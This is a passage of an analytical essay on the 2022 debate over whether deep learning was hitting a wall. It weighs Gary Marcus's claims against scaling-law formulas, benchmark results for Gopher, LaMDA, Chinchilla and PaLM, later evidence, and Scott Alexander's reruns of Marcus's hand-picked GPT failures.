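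Nando de Freitas, a senior researcher at DeepMind, answered the article on Twitter on 14 May. "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" he wrote. He said the remaining work was to make models bigger, safer, more efficient and faster, with "smarter memory", more kinds of input and "INNOVATIVE DATA". "Solving these scaling challenges is what will deliver AGI," he wrote. He thought philosophy about symbols was unnecessary because big networks "have no issue creating them and manipulating them". He also endorsed the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods with more computation have repeatedly beaten attempts to build human knowledge into machines, though he found the lesson sweet.

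De Freitas was arguing with The Next Web and did not name Marcus, but his was the first prominent reply that spring to contain a real argument against the essay's position. His view was less extreme than his slogan, "it's all about scale," suggested. He counted smarter memory as a scaling challenge and called for research on S4, a new network design for handling long sequences. Most people would call these new methods, so he was not defending scaling alone. He said that solving the remaining problems would deliver AGI, not that it had already arrived.

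Marcus's later accounts omit these distinctions. In 2023 he wrote that a DeepMind executive had declared AGI basically solved. In Fortune (2025) he used de Freitas's list to illustrate the belief that AGI would come "simply by adding more and more data and GPUs" (the chips used to train neural networks), but he cut the list off after "compute efficient", leaving out the items that fit this description worst.

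But de Freitas did not answer Marcus's question of why anyone should expect bigger networks to become trustworthy. He put "safer" on a list of scaling challenges without explaining how scale would help. He also gave no evidence that networks could handle symbols without difficulty.

### Marcus starts a newsletter

Marcus saw the thread that same morning and started a Substack newsletter in response. In the first issue, *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, he used "Alt Intelligence", a term he credited to Naveen Rao, for the attempt to replace human-like thinking with massive amounts of data. He didn't mind people pursuing it, but he objected to their "hubris" and their habit of ignoring or ridiculing linguists, psychologists and philosophers. He named de Freitas's view "Scaling-Uber-Alles", but he read it more accurately than he did later, admitting that the name was "not entirely fair"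 because de Freitas knew that making models bigger would not be enough.

His main evidence was a set of errors by the newest systems. DALL-E 2 could not reliably put a red cube on top of a blue one. Flamingo, a DeepMind system that answers questions about images, misunderstood a picture that one of the company's researchers had shown it. Gato produced three captions for a photograph of a baseball pitcher, and two of them included players who were not visible. Marcus gave the Gato example in Scientific American that June, and TechLife's *Gary Marcus Publicly Yells That Hinton And Musk* summarises it.

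The cubes are a good answer to the claim that networks have "no issue" with symbols, because one clear failure is enough to refute a claim that strong. They are weaker evidence against deep learning in general, because the older model that Marcus says did better on the same cubes was also a neural network. At least part of the fault must therefore lie in DALL-E 2's particular design. The comparison still supports his view that progress in some areas can come with no progress, or even a decline, in others.

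Marcus also disputed Sutton's lesson. He thought it described the past fairly well but was a poor guide to the future. He argued that almost all the world's software still depends on knowledge that programmers put in by hand. He cited Flash Fill, a feature developed by Sumit Gulwani that learns what a user wants from a single example, using classical programming rather than large amounts of data. Marcus did not think any pure deep learning system could match it.

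Murray Shanahan, the DeepMind researcher who had tested Flamingo, partly agreed with Marcus. Shanahan wrote that he saw "very little in Gato to suggest that scaling alone" would lead to human-level generalisation, but he didn't call for a return to symbols.

### LeCun's list and Hinton's challenge

Ten days after his Facebook joke, LeCun posted a long thread about what he called the "raging debate". *Human Level AI* (2022) reproduces its main points. LeCun wrote that scaling up is "necessary but not sufficient", because "we are still missing some fundamental concepts". He thought some of these, such as better ways for machines to learn from unlabelled data, might come soon. But nobody knew how many more there were, so nobody could say how long human-level AI would take. The Decoder's *Scaling Uber Alles* quotes his conclusion: "We have a number of obstacles to clear, and we don't know how."

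LeCun's thread suggests that not all of Marcus's critics believed in scaling alone. In June, Marcus wrote in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* that he and LeCun were "in complete agreement" that scale alone was unlikely to be enough. They still disagreed about where the missing ideas would come from. LeCun looked for them within deep learning, and O'Reilly's *Closer to AGI?* quotes him as saying that "a few others" believed symbols to be necessary. His thread therefore did little to strengthen or weaken Marcus's case for hybrid systems.

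Agreement did not improve relations between Marcus and LeCun. By September, Marcus was complaining in *How New are Yann LeCun’s “New” Ideas?* that LeCun had taken "numerous digs" at the essay's title and then taken up his positions without giving him credit. Both men had used the image of a ladder that will never reach the moon. LeCun told the news site ZDNet that Marcus was "not an AI person" and had never written a peer-reviewed paper on AI. Marcus had published several, and ZDNet added a correction. Marcus later wrote in *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead* that his campaign against scaling, which he dates from the Nautilus essay, "nearly cost me my career".

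Geoffrey Hinton, the essay's main target, also replied publicly. On 1 June he appeared on *The Robot Brains*, a podcast hosted by the roboticist Pieter Abbeel, and he returned a week later to take listeners' questions (*The Robot Brains Podcast*, 2022). According to a rough English translation of TechLife's report, he disputed in the first episode that deep learning was hitting a wall. He said that anyone who believed it was should list things deep learning can't do, and that within five years researchers would show it had done them. Marcus replied in an open letter on Twitter that he and Ernest Davis had already written such a list, and that he had offered Musk a $100,000 bet the week before.

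Hinton had also given deep learning five years to outperform radiologists. Still, this challenge was better than the April jokes because it asked for specific tasks, which the essay had not named. But it doesn't fully answer Marcus's argument. If researchers accomplished the listed tasks by inventing new methods, Hinton would be right that deep learning had not hit a wall, and Marcus could still be right that scaling alone was not enough.

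Hinton repeated his view later that year, when VentureBeat asked him about the ten years since the ImageNet result. Deep learning "hasn't hit a wall", he said, and its recent progress had been "amazing". LeCun said that there were "no walls being hit" and that progress was, if anything, accelerating. But he also disagreed with people who thought everything was worked out and "it's just a matter of making those models bigger". Marcus told VentureBeat that there had certainly been progress, but that the field was "fairly stuck on common sense knowledge and reasoning about the physical world". All three could be right, because Hinton and LeCun were talking about deep learning as a whole, while Marcus had chosen the areas where he thought it was weakest.

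Other scholars shared some of Marcus's doubts. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told VentureBeat that if Hinton and LeCun meant anything grander than sorting images by their labels, "it's all hype". Steven Pinker, who had supervised Marcus's doctorate, defended the way Marcus and Davis tested language models. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, Pinker argued that scientists should keep devising "more clever empirical tests" instead of settling permanently on one benchmark. But he thought it was probably a mistake to ask whether scaling would produce AGI, because he considered "general intelligence" a meaningless concept.

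Researchers were also arguing on Connectionists, a long-running mailing list for people who study neural networks. On 25 June yschoe (2022), in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, described an "on-going debate" there between supporters of symbols and supporters of networks. yschoe recommended a new Noema essay by LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning as a balanced guide to it. LeCun and Browning called the idea that scaling up alone would lead to human-like intelligence one of the "silliest bits of hype". They thought the main question was whether programmers have to build symbol manipulation into a machine or whether a network can learn it.

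## Evidence from scaling curves and benchmarks

The essay's suggestion that scaling might already be running into limits is the part that measurements can test best, but the jokes and threads of spring 2022 hardly addressed it. The available evidence included a scaling formula published by Kaplan and colleagues, long tables of results in the two papers Marcus cited, and two more large models, one from DeepMind and one from Google, both presented within four weeks of the essay.

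### What the formula predicts

For models with more than enough training data, Kaplan and colleagues fitted this equation:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L is the loss and N is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode the vocabulary. The large constant depends on how a program splits text into tokens and means little in itself. The exponent matters more because it determines how much the loss falls as N grows. Multiplying N by ten multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, whatever the starting size.

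The formula gives a loss of 2.38 for a model with 1 billion parameters, 1.99 for 10 billion and 1.67 for 100 billion. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so these figures correspond to typical probabilities of about 9%, 14% and 19%. The first tenfold increase adds 9 billion parameters and lowers the loss by 0.38, while the second adds 90 billion and lowers it by only 0.32. Halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters. The matching formula for computation has an exponent of only 0.05, so halving the loss would take about a million times as much computation.

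Taken literally, then, the essay's "point of diminishing returns" lies at the very start of the curve, and nobody could still have been approaching it in 2022. Gwern, in *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, argues that the phrase really means returns worse than the known power laws predict. That is a sensible rule, but people who say that scaling is breaking down may still mean any of several things:

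- Loss falls more slowly than the fitted law predicts, so the curve bends.
- Loss falls on schedule, but the model gets no better at the tasks people care about.
- The model does get better, but so slowly that the money would do more good elsewhere.
- No kind of training gains from more scale, whether on ordinary text, on reasoning problems or on tasks that a model carries out by itself on a computer.

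Only the last of these would be a wall for deep learning as a whole, which is what the essay's title suggests. Marcus's evidence in Nautilus was about toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, and he did not deny that loss was still falling. Two years earlier, Kaplan and colleagues had called for research into whether lower loss leads to better results on language tasks. They also raised the opposite possibility, that a smooth curve might hide sudden changes in ability.

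Text is never fully predictable, so even the best model has some loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore writes the scaling law as L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α), where L∞ is this minimum loss and C is model size, data or computation. The raw loss flattens as it approaches L∞ even when the law holds, so flattening alone does not show that the law has failed. If the law holds, plotting L(C) − L∞ against C on logarithmic axes gives a straight line, and a bend in that line would be a departure from the law.

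Kaplan's team expected the scaling trend to break down eventually. They recommended using additional computation to train much bigger models on only slightly more data, and at some point their formulas would predict a lower loss than so little data could support. They put that point at roughly 10,000 petaflop-days of computation (a petaflop-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day), a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, but thought these figures might be off by a factor of ten either way. Gopher, the DeepMind model in one of Marcus's two sources, had used about 6,700 petaflop-days. The biggest models of early 2022 were therefore entering the range where the original formulas had to fail. Marcus could have cited this, which would have been a better argument than his comparison with Moore's law.

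### What Gopher's results showed

*Scaling Language Models* compares Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, with five smaller models of the same general design, the smallest with 44 million. DeepMind trained all six on 300 billion tokens from the same collection, so differences between them come almost entirely from size and the computation that goes with it. On 16 of 152 tasks, Gopher did no better than the best of the models with up to 7.1 billion parameters. It beat that model's score by up to 25% on 57 tasks and by more than 25% on 79.

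Average gains were not shrinking either. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests for language models, DeepMind's models averaged 37.8% at 1.4 billion parameters, 41.3% at 7.1 billion and 54.0% at 280 billion. That is about 5 points per tenfold increase in size between the first two models and about 8 points between the last two. Some of the acceleration is an artefact, because small models score close to chance on many of these tasks, and progress doesn't show until a model scores above chance.

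The same effect makes it risky to infer a wall from a flat curve. On a reading test from high-school English exams, the 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 26.0% and the 7.1-billion-parameter model 30.6%, little better than guessing among four answers. Gopher scored 71.6%, slightly more than the 69.4% scored by people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Someone who saw only the smaller models' scores could easily have concluded that reading comprehension did not improve with scale.

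Of the four measures Marcus listed, reasoning gives his argument the most support. One BIG-bench task asks whether an argument is logically valid, and all six models scored between 50% and 52%, about what guessing would produce. On another task, which asks when an event could have happened, Gopher scored 19%, lower than any of the smaller models. Gopher also did worse than smaller models on high-school mathematics. Marcus fairly reported the DeepMind team's conclusion that for some kinds of mathematical and logical reasoning "it is unlikely that scale alone will lead to performance breakthroughs".

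Marcus's claim about common sense was also fair, though the case for it is weaker. The gains from size were modest, partly because the smaller models already did quite well. But three models from different developers, with between 175 and 530 billion parameters, scored within 1.5 points of one another on two of the tests, and all were well below human level. The team thought that making models even bigger might not help much, but said more research was needed to be sure.

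The results on toxicity were mixed. DeepMind had each model continue about 10,000 sentence openings 25 times each, and scored the results with software that detects rude or disrespectful comments. Bigger models matched the tone of the opening more closely, so a toxic opening got a more toxic continuation. This effect levelled off at around 7 billion parameters. With no opening, toxicity was low at every size. Bigger models were also better at recognising toxic comments. "Falter" is an odd word for this because it implies earlier progress, and there was no reason to expect any. The models were trained only to predict text, and a rude continuation of a rude text is a good prediction.

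The essay misdescribes its source on truthfulness. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and its creators had found that larger models tended to do worse on it. The larger Gopher models did better, which *Scaling Language Models* presents as a reversal of the earlier trend. With no worked examples in the prompt, the models scored 21.7% at 1.4 billion parameters, 23.0% at 7.1 billion and 29.5% at 280 billion, compared with 22.6% for random guessing. With ten examples, they scored 22.0%, 22.9% and 43.7%. Marcus may have had the earlier models in mind, but he was writing about models larger than GPT-3, and the earlier tests included none.

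Still, 29.5% is a poor score, and another result fits his suspicions better. DeepMind tested the models on sorting claims into true, false and not settled by the evidence, without letting them look anything up. Bigger models had learned more facts and were better at telling true claims from false ones. But above about 1 billion parameters, they got no better at telling false claims from unsettled ones, which meant they were no better at identifying which facts they lacked.

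### What LaMDA's results showed

Marcus's other source was the LaMDA paper, which he summarised as showing that bigger models are more fluent but "no more trustworthy". Thoppilan and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge replies from models of three sizes. They then fine-tuned the models, training them further on human-labelled examples, and repeated the ratings. The table shows the percentage of replies that passed each test. The "supported" row shows the percentage of replies with factual claims that were backed up by a reliable source.

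| Reply is | 2 billion parameters | 8 billion | 137 billion | 137 billion, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 76.6 | 79.1 | 80.2 | 92.3 |
| Specific | 46.5 | 46.5 | 49.8 | 79.0 |
| Interesting | 10.8 | 11.3 | 15.8 | 25.7 |
| Safe | 84.8 | 87.5 | 88.0 | 95.2 |
| Supported | 45.0 | 47.1 | 57.9 | 73.2 |

Increasing model size alone raised the share of supported claims by 13 points, compared with 3 to 5 points on measures of conversational quality. Marcus's summary is therefore nearly the opposite of what happened on facts. He was closer to right about safety, which rose by 3 points, almost all of it between 2 and 8 billion parameters. The paper's abstract encouraged his reading, but the introduction suggests that the abstract's remark about smaller improvements refers to how far the models remained below human level. The largest model was more trustworthy than the small ones, but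 it still wasn't trustworthy, since it made unsupported claims in 42% of the replies that contained any claims.

Fine-tuning improved LaMDA more than increasing its size did. Crowdworkers held several thousand conversations with LaMDA and rated its replies, and Google trained the model to predict those ratings for its own drafts. The system could then discard drafts likely to be unsafe and send the best of the rest. To improve accuracy, Google also trained the model to send queries to a search system, a calculator and a translator, and to revise its drafts using the results. For example, LaMDA drafted a claim that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired Joan Miró, searched for support, found none, and wrote about her flower arranging instead.

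After fine-tuning, even the 2-billion-parameter model scored 93.8% on safety, well above the 88.0% of the 137-billion-parameter model without it. This is good evidence that scaling alone was an inefficient way to make replies safe, and Marcus could have made more of it. It gives less support to his case for symbols. Search systems and calculators are conventional software, but about 10 of the 15 points that fine-tuning added to the "supported" score came from training on ratings, before the model had any tools.

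### Chinchilla and the shortage of data

Before March 2022 was over, another DeepMind team had explained why extra parameters were buying so little. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find the best way to spend a fixed amount of computation. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and learned from 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the results with a formula that counts size and data separately:

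L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the lowest loss possible, the next term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the last is the penalty for having too little data. If D stays fixed, increasing N shrinks only the middle term, and the loss levels off at E + B/D^β however large the model gets. Labs had been increasing N while keeping D nearly fixed. Megatron-Turing NLG, from Nvidia and Microsoft, had 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3, yet it, GPT-3 and Gopher were each trained on roughly 300 billion tokens. The common-sense scores that hardly changed came from these three models.

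Kaplan and colleagues had advised favouring size. For a tenfold increase in computation, they recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and using only 1.8 times more data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the earlier advice seems at first to contradict the exponents Kaplan and colleagues reported, which have loss falling faster with data than with parameters.

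Hoffmann's team traced the error partly to the training schedule. Training normally makes smaller adjustments towards the end, and Kaplan's team had used one fixed schedule for every run. This made training on smaller amounts of data look less effective than it was, which contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than data. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) examines a difference in how the two teams counted parameters. Kaplan's team left out those for the vocabulary, which make up a large share of the total in small models, while Hoffmann's team included them.

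DeepMind tested the new recipe by training Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same amount of computation as training Gopher. The two models otherwise differed only in small ways, such as the version of the training procedure.

| Test | What it measures | Gopher (280 billion) | Chinchilla (70 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% |
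| BIG-bench, 62 tasks | Mixed | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| TruthfulQA, no examples | Resisting misconceptions | 29.5% | 43.6% |
| WinoGrande | Common sense | 70.1% | 74.9% |
| HellaSwag | Common sense | 79.2% | 80.8% |
| PIQA | Common sense about physical objects | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| Average toxicity, no opening given | Rudeness, from 0 to 1 | 0.081 | 0.087 |

Of the measures on Marcus's list, Chinchilla improved most on truthfulness, scoring 66.7% with ten examples in the prompt. Common sense improved a little, and toxicity did not change. Forecasters had expected the best MMLU score to reach 63.4% by June 2023, and Chinchilla exceeded that 15 months early. Scores fell on college mathematics, formal logic and mathematical induction.

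These results are strong evidence against one reading of the essay. Marcus was right that adding parameters was bringing disappointing returns in early 2022. But the cause was a poor balance between model size and training data, which DeepMind corrected without adding symbols or new components. Marcus had doubted that more data would be enough, but it greatly improved truthfulness.

The same work also suggested that the supply of good text could eventually run short. By its estimates, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 21 trillion tokens and 221 times Gopher's computation to be worth building, and one with ten trillion would need 216 trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues also noticed a slight curvature in how loss fell with computation, which may have been an early sign of a bend, though they still used straight power laws for their main forecasts. They had only two large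 models to compare, Chinchilla and Gopher, with nothing in between.

### PaLM and written-out reasoning

Google presented PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, on 4 April 2022. In *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, Narang and Chowdhery (2022) reported its results on 58 BIG-bench tasks. The average score was still rising by about the same amount each time the model's size was multiplied by the same factor, which they took as a sign that gains from scale "have not yet plateaued". PaLM also did better than the average person on these tasks. It beat all earlier large models on 28 of 29 widely used language tests, some of which covered common sense.

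The most surprising result was in mathematics, where Gopher's size had helped so little. GSM8K is a collection of word problems for schoolchildren. PaLM solved 58% of them after seeing eight worked examples, close to the 60% average for children aged nine to twelve. The previous best was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on 7,500 such problems and combined with a calculator and a program for checking answers. PaLM's score also depended on a calculator, but on this test its larger network and better prompts more than made up for having no checking program and no special training on such problems.

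But PaLM's score depended on chain-of-thought prompting as well as scale. In this method, each sample answer sets out the reasoning steps before the result, and the model then does the same for the new problem. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) suggests that the method helps most when the problem is hard and takes several steps, the model is large, and scores otherwise rise little with model size. The biggest gain in its arithmetic experiments was PaLM's on GSM8K. Narang and Chowdhery also suspected that reading numbers one digit at a time helped PaLM.

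The DeepMind team's forecast that scale alone would not bring a breakthrough in reasoning therefore held up, strictly speaking. But the breakthrough came within a few months, from a different way of writing the prompt. Gopher's curve had been flat partly because the prompts asked for an answer straight away, without room to work it out. This result is awkward for both sides, because scaling needed a new method, but that method left the network unchanged and worked best in very large models.

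### BIG-bench and the tasks left behind

The BIG-bench collaboration, which had 442 authors, published results on 204 tasks in June 2022. Marcus called the paper the most important empirical article of the week and said it showed that his essay had been "basically accurate". He wrote that many things improved with scale, but not all: "The stuff that isn't scaling is the 'wall'." He also quoted the paper's conclusion that progress would "require new approaches, rather than scale alone". Hecate He (2022), reporting on the paper for Synced, wrote that social bias often increased with scale when the context was broad or ambiguous, though it could decrease when the context was narrow and clear.

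In March, Marcus had suggested that scaling in general might be approaching diminishing returns. When he finally said what the wall was, his claim had shifted somewhat, and the wall now consisted of whichever tasks were not improving at the time. Any large and varied set of tests will include some of those, so by this definition there will nearly always be a wall somewhere. The claim becomes interesting only if the same tasks fail to improve for years.

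Researchers soon built a benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, that could test Marcus's claim. *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023) notes that the best models had already beaten the average human rater on 65% of the tasks in the original BIG-bench. The researchers selected tasks on which no model had yet done so. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), they also dropped any task that was too small, lacked human scores or was hard to mark automatically, which left 23. These covered mathematics, common sense, logic and language, so they were a fair sample of the weaknesses Marcus had described.

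By early 2025, the leading models had near-perfect scores on many of the 23 tasks, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). These scores somewhat exaggerate the improvement. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) found that models could solve some problems by shortcuts. For example, in a task about recognising shapes from drawing commands, three commands to draw a line always meant a triangle. Most of the problems also needed only a few steps of reasoning.

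Google DeepMind therefore replaced each of the 23 tasks with a harder one that tested similar skills but had longer texts, more steps and fewer shortcuts. In the first round of tests, in February 2025, the best general-purpose model averaged 9.8% and the best reasoning model averaged 44.8%. The two models differed in more than their training, so training may not explain the whole gap. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the newer training improved reasoning in a way that ordinary scaling had not by then.

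### Returns from scale in 2025 and 2026

The scaling curves have held up well. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), model performance has improved predictably across six orders of magnitude in model size, from small research models to systems that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) attributes the scaling law's influence to this wide range, since the exponents are small. If the curves had started to bend in the spring of 2022, forecasts of large models' performance based on small models should have begun to fail soon afterwards.

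The laws do have conditions. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) stresses that researchers usually measure them with the model's design and training data held constant. The number of parameters has also become a worse guide to how much a company has scaled a model, because a lab can now scale up a great deal by training on more data without making the model larger. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) describes later studies in which the laws still held for models trained on much more data than Hoffmann's recipe calls for. Companies have a good reason to build such models, because a smaller model costs less to run. The essay's talk of "bigger" models fits this kind of scaling poorly.

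Some of the same studies connected the loss to scores on practical tasks. This is relevant to Marcus's complaint that the scaling laws measured the wrong thing, because it means that a falling loss has been a useful guide to more than word prediction. It does not settle whether the tasks measure comprehension.

The case for a limit on scaling is stronger when it rests on cost. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 although, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, its technical improvements were consistent with the scaling laws. Apparently those improvements were not worth the price. One company's decision about one product is thin evidence, but it is unsurprising if every further 11% cut in loss takes ten times the computation. At that rate, a lab will sooner or later find a better use for its money, even if the scaling curve has not bent. Such a limit would depend on current prices and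 methods, so cheaper chips or better training could move it.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, most directly separate the effect of scale from that of newer methods. They collected results for about 7,000 versions of language models from 2022 to 2026 on six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they estimated a boundary: the score that only the best models reach with a given amount of computation in pretraining (the initial training on text). They fitted the boundary to older models and checked whether it still described newer ones. If it did, later progress must have come mainly from more computation, but if newer models kept scoring above it, something else must have improved as well.

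On four of the six benchmarks, the old boundary still worked well, and the share of newer models below it was within two percentage points of the expected share. A given amount of pretraining produced about the same performance as before, whereas a wall would imply that it produced less. In mathematical reasoning, the boundary kept advancing. Newer models scored higher with the same pretraining computation, presumably because of better data, reinforcement learning and more computation spent on each answer. Some of these changes are also scaling, of a different kind, but the method of Zhang and colleagues cannot separate their effects.

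Nobody can make the same division as neatly for truthfulness, because companies now fine-tune nearly every model before release. A recent model's score therefore mixes the effects of scale with those of human ratings, search tools and other additions. The 2022 results are still some of the cleanest evidence, because DeepMind and Google published scores for models that had learned only from text. Scale improved truthfulness substantially in those models, and fine-tuning LaMDA then improved factual support slightly more than a 68-fold increase in size had. Progress in common sense is easier to assess, since it was among the skills tested in BIG-Bench Hard. Models went from scoring below the average human rater on that benchmark to near-perfect scores on many of its tasks. Larger models, better prompts and better training all contributed, and no published comparison has fully separated their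 effects.

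## Evidence from hand-picked errors

Benchmark scores played a small part in the essay. Marcus based much of his case on individual wrong answers, the best known of which is about cranberry juice. It came from a method that he and Ernest Davis often used. They would write a short story or question that any adult could handle, give it to a language model, and publish the result. "Ernie and I like to break things," Marcus wrote in *What does it mean when an AI fails* in June 2022. The method quickly shows that a model is unreliable, but it is much harder to infer from a bad answer what the model lacks or what its successors will be able to do.

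### The tests behind the cranberry juice

Douglas Summers-Stay, a colleague with access to GPT-3, ran the tests for Marcus and Davis in August 2020, although the Nautilus essay introduces the example with the words "when we typed this". OpenAI had not given Marcus and Davis access. According to Marcus, Greg Brockman promised in 2020 to invite them and never did. Marcus and Davis published six of the failures in MIT Technology Review's *GPT-3, Bloviator*. The full record is in Marcus and Davis (2020), *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, which lists 157 runs of about 80 different prompts.

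Summers-Stay ran most prompts twice, at different "temperatures", a setting that controls how much chance goes into picking the next word. At zero, the program always picks the most probable word. At 0.7, it sometimes picks a less probable one, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

In the juice story, the drinker sniffs the glass first but has a bad cold and can't smell anything. The ending Marcus quotes in the essay, in which the drinker dies, came at temperature zero. At temperature 0.7, the drinker survived, enjoyed the juice, and stopped only on seeing a brother's face. Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure too, because the brother had no reason to look concerned. This standard is harsh for fiction, but the death at temperature zero is a real mistake.

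Marcus and Davis also tried the story with bleach, suntan lotion and lubricant instead of grape juice. At temperature zero, GPT-3's continuation had the drinker end up in hospital all three times, and Marcus and Davis counted all three as successes. But GPT-3 had responded to grape juice in almost the same way, which a list of errors alone would not have shown. The story mentions sniffing the glass, which probably suggested poison whatever the glass contained, so the three successes are not much better evidence of understanding than the failure.

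The record also contains successes on some of the prompts that MIT Technology Review printed as failures. One prompt is about getting a dining table through a doorway that is too narrow. GPT-3's solution at temperature zero was to saw the door in half, and at 0.7 it was to take the table apart. In another prompt, someone stirs lemonade with a cigarette. At 0.7 the continuation moved on to the founding of the Cremation Association of North America, but at zero it was plausible: the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass. The article linked to the complete list, so Marcus and Davis didn't hide the successes, but most readers would have seen only the failures.

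Marcus and Davis openly described how they chose the prompts. They wrote them to be difficult, tried them first on AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that used a version of GPT-3, and dropped any that got a reasonable answer, without counting how many they dropped. The final tally was 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, which they called "essentially meaningless" numbers. They also asked other researchers not to use the collection to measure progress.

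They were right that the tally doesn't give an error rate. Their filter kept only prompts that had failed on one version of GPT-3, yet nearly half of the runs of those prompts on another version succeeded. The two versions were not identical, but chance and settings could account for much of the difference in results.

Marcus and Davis expected readers to object that a different wording often produces the right answer. They had gotten the right answer themselves by telling GPT-3 that its job was to spot dangerous mixtures and offering it "dangerous" and "safe" as options. It then chose "safe" for the two juices. They replied that nobody can tell in advance which wording will work. That is a good reason not to trust the system with medical advice, but a weaker reason to think it has no information about juice. Still, a blind guess between two options would also be right half the time.

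### Alexander reruns the old failures

In early June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, took up these examples in *My Bet*. He had predicted that newer models would soon fix DALL-E 2's mistakes, and when some readers asked why he was so sure, he described a pattern he saw in the history of AI. A company releases an impressive model. Somebody, "usually Gary Marcus", finds trivial tasks that it fails and argues that they require true intelligence. A bigger model then does those tasks, and the critics move on to slightly less trivial ones.

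Alexander checked the pattern by giving the latest version of GPT-3 prompts that older models had failed. He began with nine from Marcus's January 2020 article about GPT-2. In a prompt about four plates with one cookie on each, GPT-2 had given the total as 24, and it had completed a sentence about a person who grew up in Hamburg by saying that they spoke fluent English. GPT-3 completed the same prompts with "four" and "German". Alexander counted five to seven of the nine answers as right, depending on how strictly they were graded. He also tried a similar prompt each time, in case OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand, and found no sign that it had.

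He then ran the six prompts that had failed in MIT Technology Review. Four now got correct answers, and he gave half credit for a fifth, for a score of 4.5 out of 6. He concluded that each deficiency Marcus had pointed out "gets corrected within a year or two". His results don't support "each", since only nine of the 15 prompts got fully correct answers.

Alexander blamed some of the remaining errors on the prompts. Both GPT-2 and the new model completed "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish". Alexander thought this was a fair guess, because people in New Jersey rarely mention that they are fluent in English. When he rewrote the sentence to ask about a first language, the new model's answer was "English". His defence is reasonable, but Marcus and Davis had objected in advance to exactly this kind of rewording.

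Alexander argued that the examples were poor evidence that the models lacked the quality Marcus had in mind, because the models could stop making every one of those errors without anybody knowing whether they had gained it. He pointed out that a programmer could fix any particular complaint about ELIZA, a very simple early chatbot, and it would still have nothing like human intelligence. He did not claim to have refuted Marcus.

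The full title of the post, *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs*, makes the further claim that size fixes such errors. Marcus identified the newer model as InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained further with human feedback, so its improvement over the 2020 GPT-3 doesn't show the effect of size. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is better evidence, since Marcus himself described GPT-3 as "pretty much just GPT-2 but bigger". *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an earlier rerun of Marcus's GPT-2 prompts in which GPT-3 handled them all. But the writer had helped GPT-3 by setting up the test as a conversation with the physicist Stephen Hawking.

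Marcus replied the next day. He agreed that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 and that "for any given example, the probability of a correct answer has gone up", but he saw "zero qualitative change". Some of the examples no longer produced errors, he wrote, but the general problems remained because larger collections of text had not given the models an internal picture of how the world works. He also denied moving the goalposts, saying they were all in his and Davis's 2019 book, *Rebooting AI*. Their tests did get harder, though. The titles in Davis's *Reports on Informal Experiments* go from common sense in 2020 to mathematics and science problems in 2023 and 2024, which roughly fits the pattern Alexander described.

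Marcus then offered to bet that he and Davis, given unrestricted access to GPT-4, could find "lots of examples" of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed, and Marcus later called it a "sucker bet". If two people try 500 prompts in a day on a model that gets 98% of them right, they will find about ten failures. Marcus could therefore have won easily even if the model was very good at all three kinds of reasoning.

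### What retesting only the failures leaves out

Davis pointed out that Alexander had retested only the prompts that the old model got wrong, so he could see improvement but not decline. The resulting bias can be large. Suppose an old model gets 50 of 100 prompts right, and someone then gives the same prompts to a new model. The table shows the average results in three hypothetical cases.

| Case | New model's total | Old failures now right | Old successes now wrong |
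|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement; every answer is a coin toss | 50 | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| No improvement; 40 prompts always succeed, 40 always fail and 20 are coin tosses | 50 | 5 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| The new model fixes half of the failures and spoils nothing | 75 | 25 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

A person who retests only the failures gets the same result in the first and last cases, although one model has not improved at all and the other has improved a great deal. The second case shows that the size of the illusory improvement depends on how much the answers vary from run to run. If each answer were a coin toss, the chance of getting at least four out of six right would be 22/64, or about 34%. The results on Alexander's six prompts could therefore have looked much better without any real progress, though nobody knows how close the answers were to coin tosses.

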